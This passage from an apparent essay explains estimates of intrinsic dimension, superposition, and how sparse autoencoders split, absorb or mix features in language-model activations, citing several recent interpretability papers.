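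Newer estimates come from diffusion models, which generate images by learning to remove noise. Suppose the data lie on a d-dimensional surface in a space of D dimensions. Adding a little noise of standard deviation σ spreads the probability over the D − d directions that leave the surface, so the density on the surface falls in proportion to 1/σ^(D−d). A diffusion model learns how the density changes as noise is added, and d can be calculated from how fast it falls.

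This approach gives much higher numbers. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) cites estimates of 66 dimensions for the handwritten digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9, in pictures of 784 pixels. If these estimates are right, the usual ten latents are far too few for handwriting, and a VAE with 200 latents has only about 50 more than it needs to encode a 9.

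The diffusion estimates have problems too. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem, 2025) points out that the original proof for one estimator covered only flat surfaces. *Energy Matching* (2025) notes that diffusion models don't learn the density at zero noise, so the estimates become unreliable on the data surface.

Schulte and Rügamer have a more basic objection to the estimates for activations. Nearly every layer of a neural network is a Lipschitz function, meaning that it can't stretch distances by more than some fixed multiple. Such a function can't turn a line into a surface, so the true dimension can't rise from one layer to the next. Yet the estimates usually rise through the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that this rise, which can't be real, reflects how evenly the variance is spread over the layer's linear directions.

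Their theorem undermines the estimates but supports the idea that wide layers have spare dimensions. A layer's activations can't have a higher intrinsic dimension than the inputs, however wide the layer is. For text, the intrinsic dimension is theoretically zero, because there are only countably many finite token sequences and a countable set of points has dimension zero. An estimate of 20 for a language model therefore describes how those points are arranged at some chosen scale.

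In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) show how much the scale matters. They fed Qwen3-8B, which is 4,096 dimensions wide, 10,000 passages that each ended in a noun. With 25 different nouns, each noun ends 400 passages, so all of a passage's 128 nearest neighbours can end in the same noun as it does. The estimate then measures how one word's representation varies with context. With 250 nouns, each noun ends only 40 passages, so at least 89 of the 128 neighbours must end in a different noun, and the estimate measures the variety of the vocabulary.

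Estimates of intrinsic dimension reflect both the continuous variation around each item and the number of different items in the sample, so changing the number of items can reverse a comparison. Nouns seemed to have a higher intrinsic dimension than prepositions, but the order flipped when Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind with 400 passages per word.

### More features than dimensions

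Research on superposition starts from the number of different items. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained small networks to store five features in two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon.

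The pentagon works because a ReLU can filter out small amounts of overlap. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 also produces a reading of 0.31 along each neighbouring direction. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and setting negative values to zero removes the false signals:

| Features present | Readings along directions 1 to 5 | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | feature 1 |
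| 1 and 3 | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | feature 2, which is absent |

When features 1 and 3 appear together, the decoder misses both and detects the one between them. If each feature is present 10% of the time, two or more appear together in only 8% of examples, so the network can make some mistakes of this kind and still have a low average error. If each is present half the time, two or more appear together in 81% of examples.

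The decoder has to be nonlinear to benefit fully from sparsity. Shi and colleagues consider two sparse features stored in one dimension. A ReLU decoder recovers both almost perfectly as they become rarer, but any linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

A layer with n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n. Elhage and colleagues therefore suggest that a real network may behave like a noisy version of a much wider network in which every feature has its own neuron.

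In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) looked for such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the activations of its middle layer. An SAE has a very wide hidden layer and a penalty that keeps most of that layer's units at zero for any one input. The largest SAE had about 34 million units, and about 12 million of them were active at least once in a sample of ten million tokens. On average, fewer than 300 were active per token.

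Templeton and colleagues observe that disentanglement research generally assumes that a model has no more features than dimensions, while work on superposition assumes it has more. They think their catalogue of features is probably orders of magnitude too small. For example, Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but they found features for only about 60% of them.

Twelve million active units don't prove that the model has twelve million features, because the SAE's builder chooses the number of units and a wide SAE can divide one feature among many of them. Shi and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. The toy models and the number of things a language model can tell apart are stronger evidence that models have more features than dimensions.

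### Both counts can be right

Suppose a set of pictures includes 1,000 kinds of object. Every picture shows three of them, and each object can vary in horizontal position, vertical position and size. Any one picture can then change continuously in 3 × 3 = 9 ways, so a layer with 100 dimensions has 91 more dimensions than there are ways to change the picture. But if we want one dimension to indicate the presence of each kind of object, we need 1,000 dimensions, which is 900 more than the layer has.

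The features of a language model are mostly like the kinds of object. Whether a text mentions Rwanda is close to a yes-or-no matter, and a yes-or-no feature adds nothing to the intrinsic dimension. If the strengths of 300 active SAE units could all vary independently, the activations would vary in up to 300 directions around that point. This is well above the estimates of 20 to 30 but still far below a width of 4,096. So a layer can have thousands of spare dimensions near every input and too few for its whole catalogue. (The choice of catalogue matters as well, much as the electrical circuit had four named quantities but two degrees of freedom.)

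The claim about spare dimensions applies directly only to the local count. If we count the whole catalogue instead, the layer has no spare dimensions. Full disentanglement is then impossible no matter how the layer is trained, because a layer with fewer neurons than features can't give every feature its own neuron.

### Spare dimensions return in sparse autoencoders

SAEs are meant to solve this problem by providing enough units for every feature. But nobody knows how many features there are, so an SAE can easily have more units than there are features in its training data. The original question then applies to the SAE too.

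For an activation vector x and its reconstruction x̂, Templeton and colleagues minimise the average of

|x − x̂|² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ |vᵢ|

where fᵢ is the activity of unit i, vᵢ is the direction that the unit adds to the reconstruction, and λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. Including the length of vᵢ stops the SAE from cheating by making the activities tiny and the directions long.

If a spare unit shares another unit's direction and each has half the activity, the penalty under this loss is the same as for one unit. The loss therefore doesn't discourage exact copies, unlike the penalty on activity alone in the previous section.

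Splitting one unit into several specialised ones can lower the loss. Suppose the network represents San Francisco slightly differently in travel writing and in technology news. A single unit has to use one direction for both, which leaves some error. Two specialised units can match both uses, and the penalty hardly changes because only one is active at a time. Templeton and colleagues found that one "San Francisco" unit in their SAE with one million units became two in the four-million version and eleven in the largest. The eleven may reflect real distinctions in the model or just be a convenient way to use spare units, and we can't tell which from the loss.

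**Absorption** happens when a specific unit takes over some of a general unit's cases. Chanin and colleagues studied it in 2024. Suppose the network has two perpendicular directions of length 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word "short". Both features are present on the word "short".

- **Two clean units:** both are active, and the penalty is λ × 2.
- **Absorption:** the "short" unit adds both directions by itself. Their sum has length √2, so the penalty is only λ × 1.41.

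Reconstruction is perfect with or without absorption, but absorption lowers the total loss. The unit for "starts with S" then doesn't activate on "short", though it still activates on other words that start with S. Someone using that unit to detect the letter would miss some cases without any obvious warning.

Shi and colleagues also list instability between random seeds among the known failures of these methods. We should expect this when different solutions have equal or nearly equal losses, because the units are then not identifiable, in the sense used for VAEs. For example, one training run might divide San Francisco by topic and another by neighbourhood.

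### Features that occur together

Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, work out when the best SAE mixes features. (Locatello is also the first author of the 2019 impossibility theorem.) They measure three quantities:

- **Rate:** the average number of active units.
- **Distortion:** the average squared reconstruction error.
- **Polysemanticity:** how far each unit's direction is from the closest true feature, averaged over units. For one unit it is 1 minus the largest squared cosine between its direction and any true feature.

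In the toy model, the true features are perpendicular directions that are either present or absent. If each unit of an SAE represents one feature, the SAE's rate (the average number of active units) and distortion (its error) always add up to the average number of features present, so it can reduce its error only by using more active units. An SAE whose units mix features can achieve a lower total.

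Their smallest example has three features and two units. An SAE with clean units has to drop one feature. Alternatively, one unit can represent two features jointly. A joint unit for features i and j beats a clean unit for j if

P(i and j) > P(j without i)

In other words, the joint unit wins if i is present more than half the time when j is. Here is a made-up case with thunder, lightning and dogs:

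| What the text mentions | Share of texts |
|---|---|
| Thunder and lightning | 15% |
| Thunder only | 5% |
| Lightning only | 2% |
| Dogs only | 30% |
| None of these | 48% |

The best pair of clean units represents thunder and dogs. It misses lightning in 17% of texts, so its distortion is 0.17. With one unit for thunder and lightning together and one for dogs, the distortion is 0.07, because the SAE makes an error only when thunder or lightning appears alone.

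This SAE has too few units, but adding more doesn't remove the incentive to mix. Three clean units reconstruct all these texts perfectly at a rate of 0.67. With a fourth, the SAE can use separate units for thunder alone, lightning alone, both together, and dogs. Reconstruction is still perfect, and the rate falls to 0.52 because no text activates more than one unit. In this case the spare unit makes the best SAE less clean. Absorption works in a similar way.

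Whether the joint unit is better depends on how often the features occur together, which is different from correlation. Two independent features that are each present 80% of the time are uncorrelated, but each usually occurs with the other, so the joint unit is still better. Mencattini and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, reducing polysemanticity without raising the rate or the distortion requires changing the training data. The toy model limits units to simple sums of features, and real activations don't satisfy its assumptions, so the exact thresholds may not carry over.

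They also used the theory to check nine common measures of SAE quality on SAEs trained on Google's Gemma. In theory, allowing more active units or more error should make cleaner units possible, but none of the measures clearly followed this pattern. On one type of SAE, the worst measure was a language model's rating of how interpretable the units are, which ordered 89% of the relevant pairs of SAEs the wrong way round, compared with 50% expected by chance. But the theorem concerns the best SAE possible under given limits, and a trained SAE with looser limits might really be more polysemantic, so failing this test is weaker evidence against a measure than it sounds.

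### Do sparse autoencoders isolate known concepts?

Testing SAEs against known factors requires text with controlled factors. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated about 380,000 sentences that varied in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They ran the sentences through the language models Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B and trained several kinds of SAE on the activations.

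By the DCI-ES scores, most units were sensitive to only one concept, and a simple readout could recover every concept almost perfectly. But compactness was low, and fully capturing one concept generally took about ten units. Most of the training pressures for disentanglement also produce clean latents, but several for each factor.

The high modularity should be treated with some caution. Mueller and colleagues measured it with a tree-based readout, the same type that scored raw pixels above a β-VAE. The SAEs scored better than the model's own neurons, but they also have many more dimensions, and DCI disentanglement can rise with the number of dimensions alone.

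A more demanding test is to change a unit and see what else changes. For each concept, Mueller and colleagues took the unit that correlated with it most strongly and set it to five times its maximum activity. They used a classifier on the model's last layer to measure the effect on every concept. Their selectivity score is the effect on the intended concept divided by the total effect on all the unrelated ones.

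| SAE type | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Top-K (keeps only the most active units) | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Trained on differences between pairs of inputs | 0.29 | 0.37 |

These averages are for training data in which two of the concepts had a correlation of 0.1. A score of 0.25 means the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. There are seven to nine unrelated values, such as "past tense" or "fantasy", so each changes by about half as much as the target. Some concepts scored much better than the average.

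Changing two units at once had almost exactly the sum of their separate effects, so the units weren't interfering with one another. Each unit affected several concepts by itself, even though its activity had seemed to track only one.

The SAE trained on pairs has a theoretical guarantee similar to the guarantees for pairs of pictures. It could still identify concepts even when two of them always occurred together in the training data. But when Mueller and colleagues changed its units, the effects were less selective than with the Top-K SAE on both models. So a unit can detect one concept cleanly without giving separate control over it, because the rest of the network may also use the unit's direction for other things.
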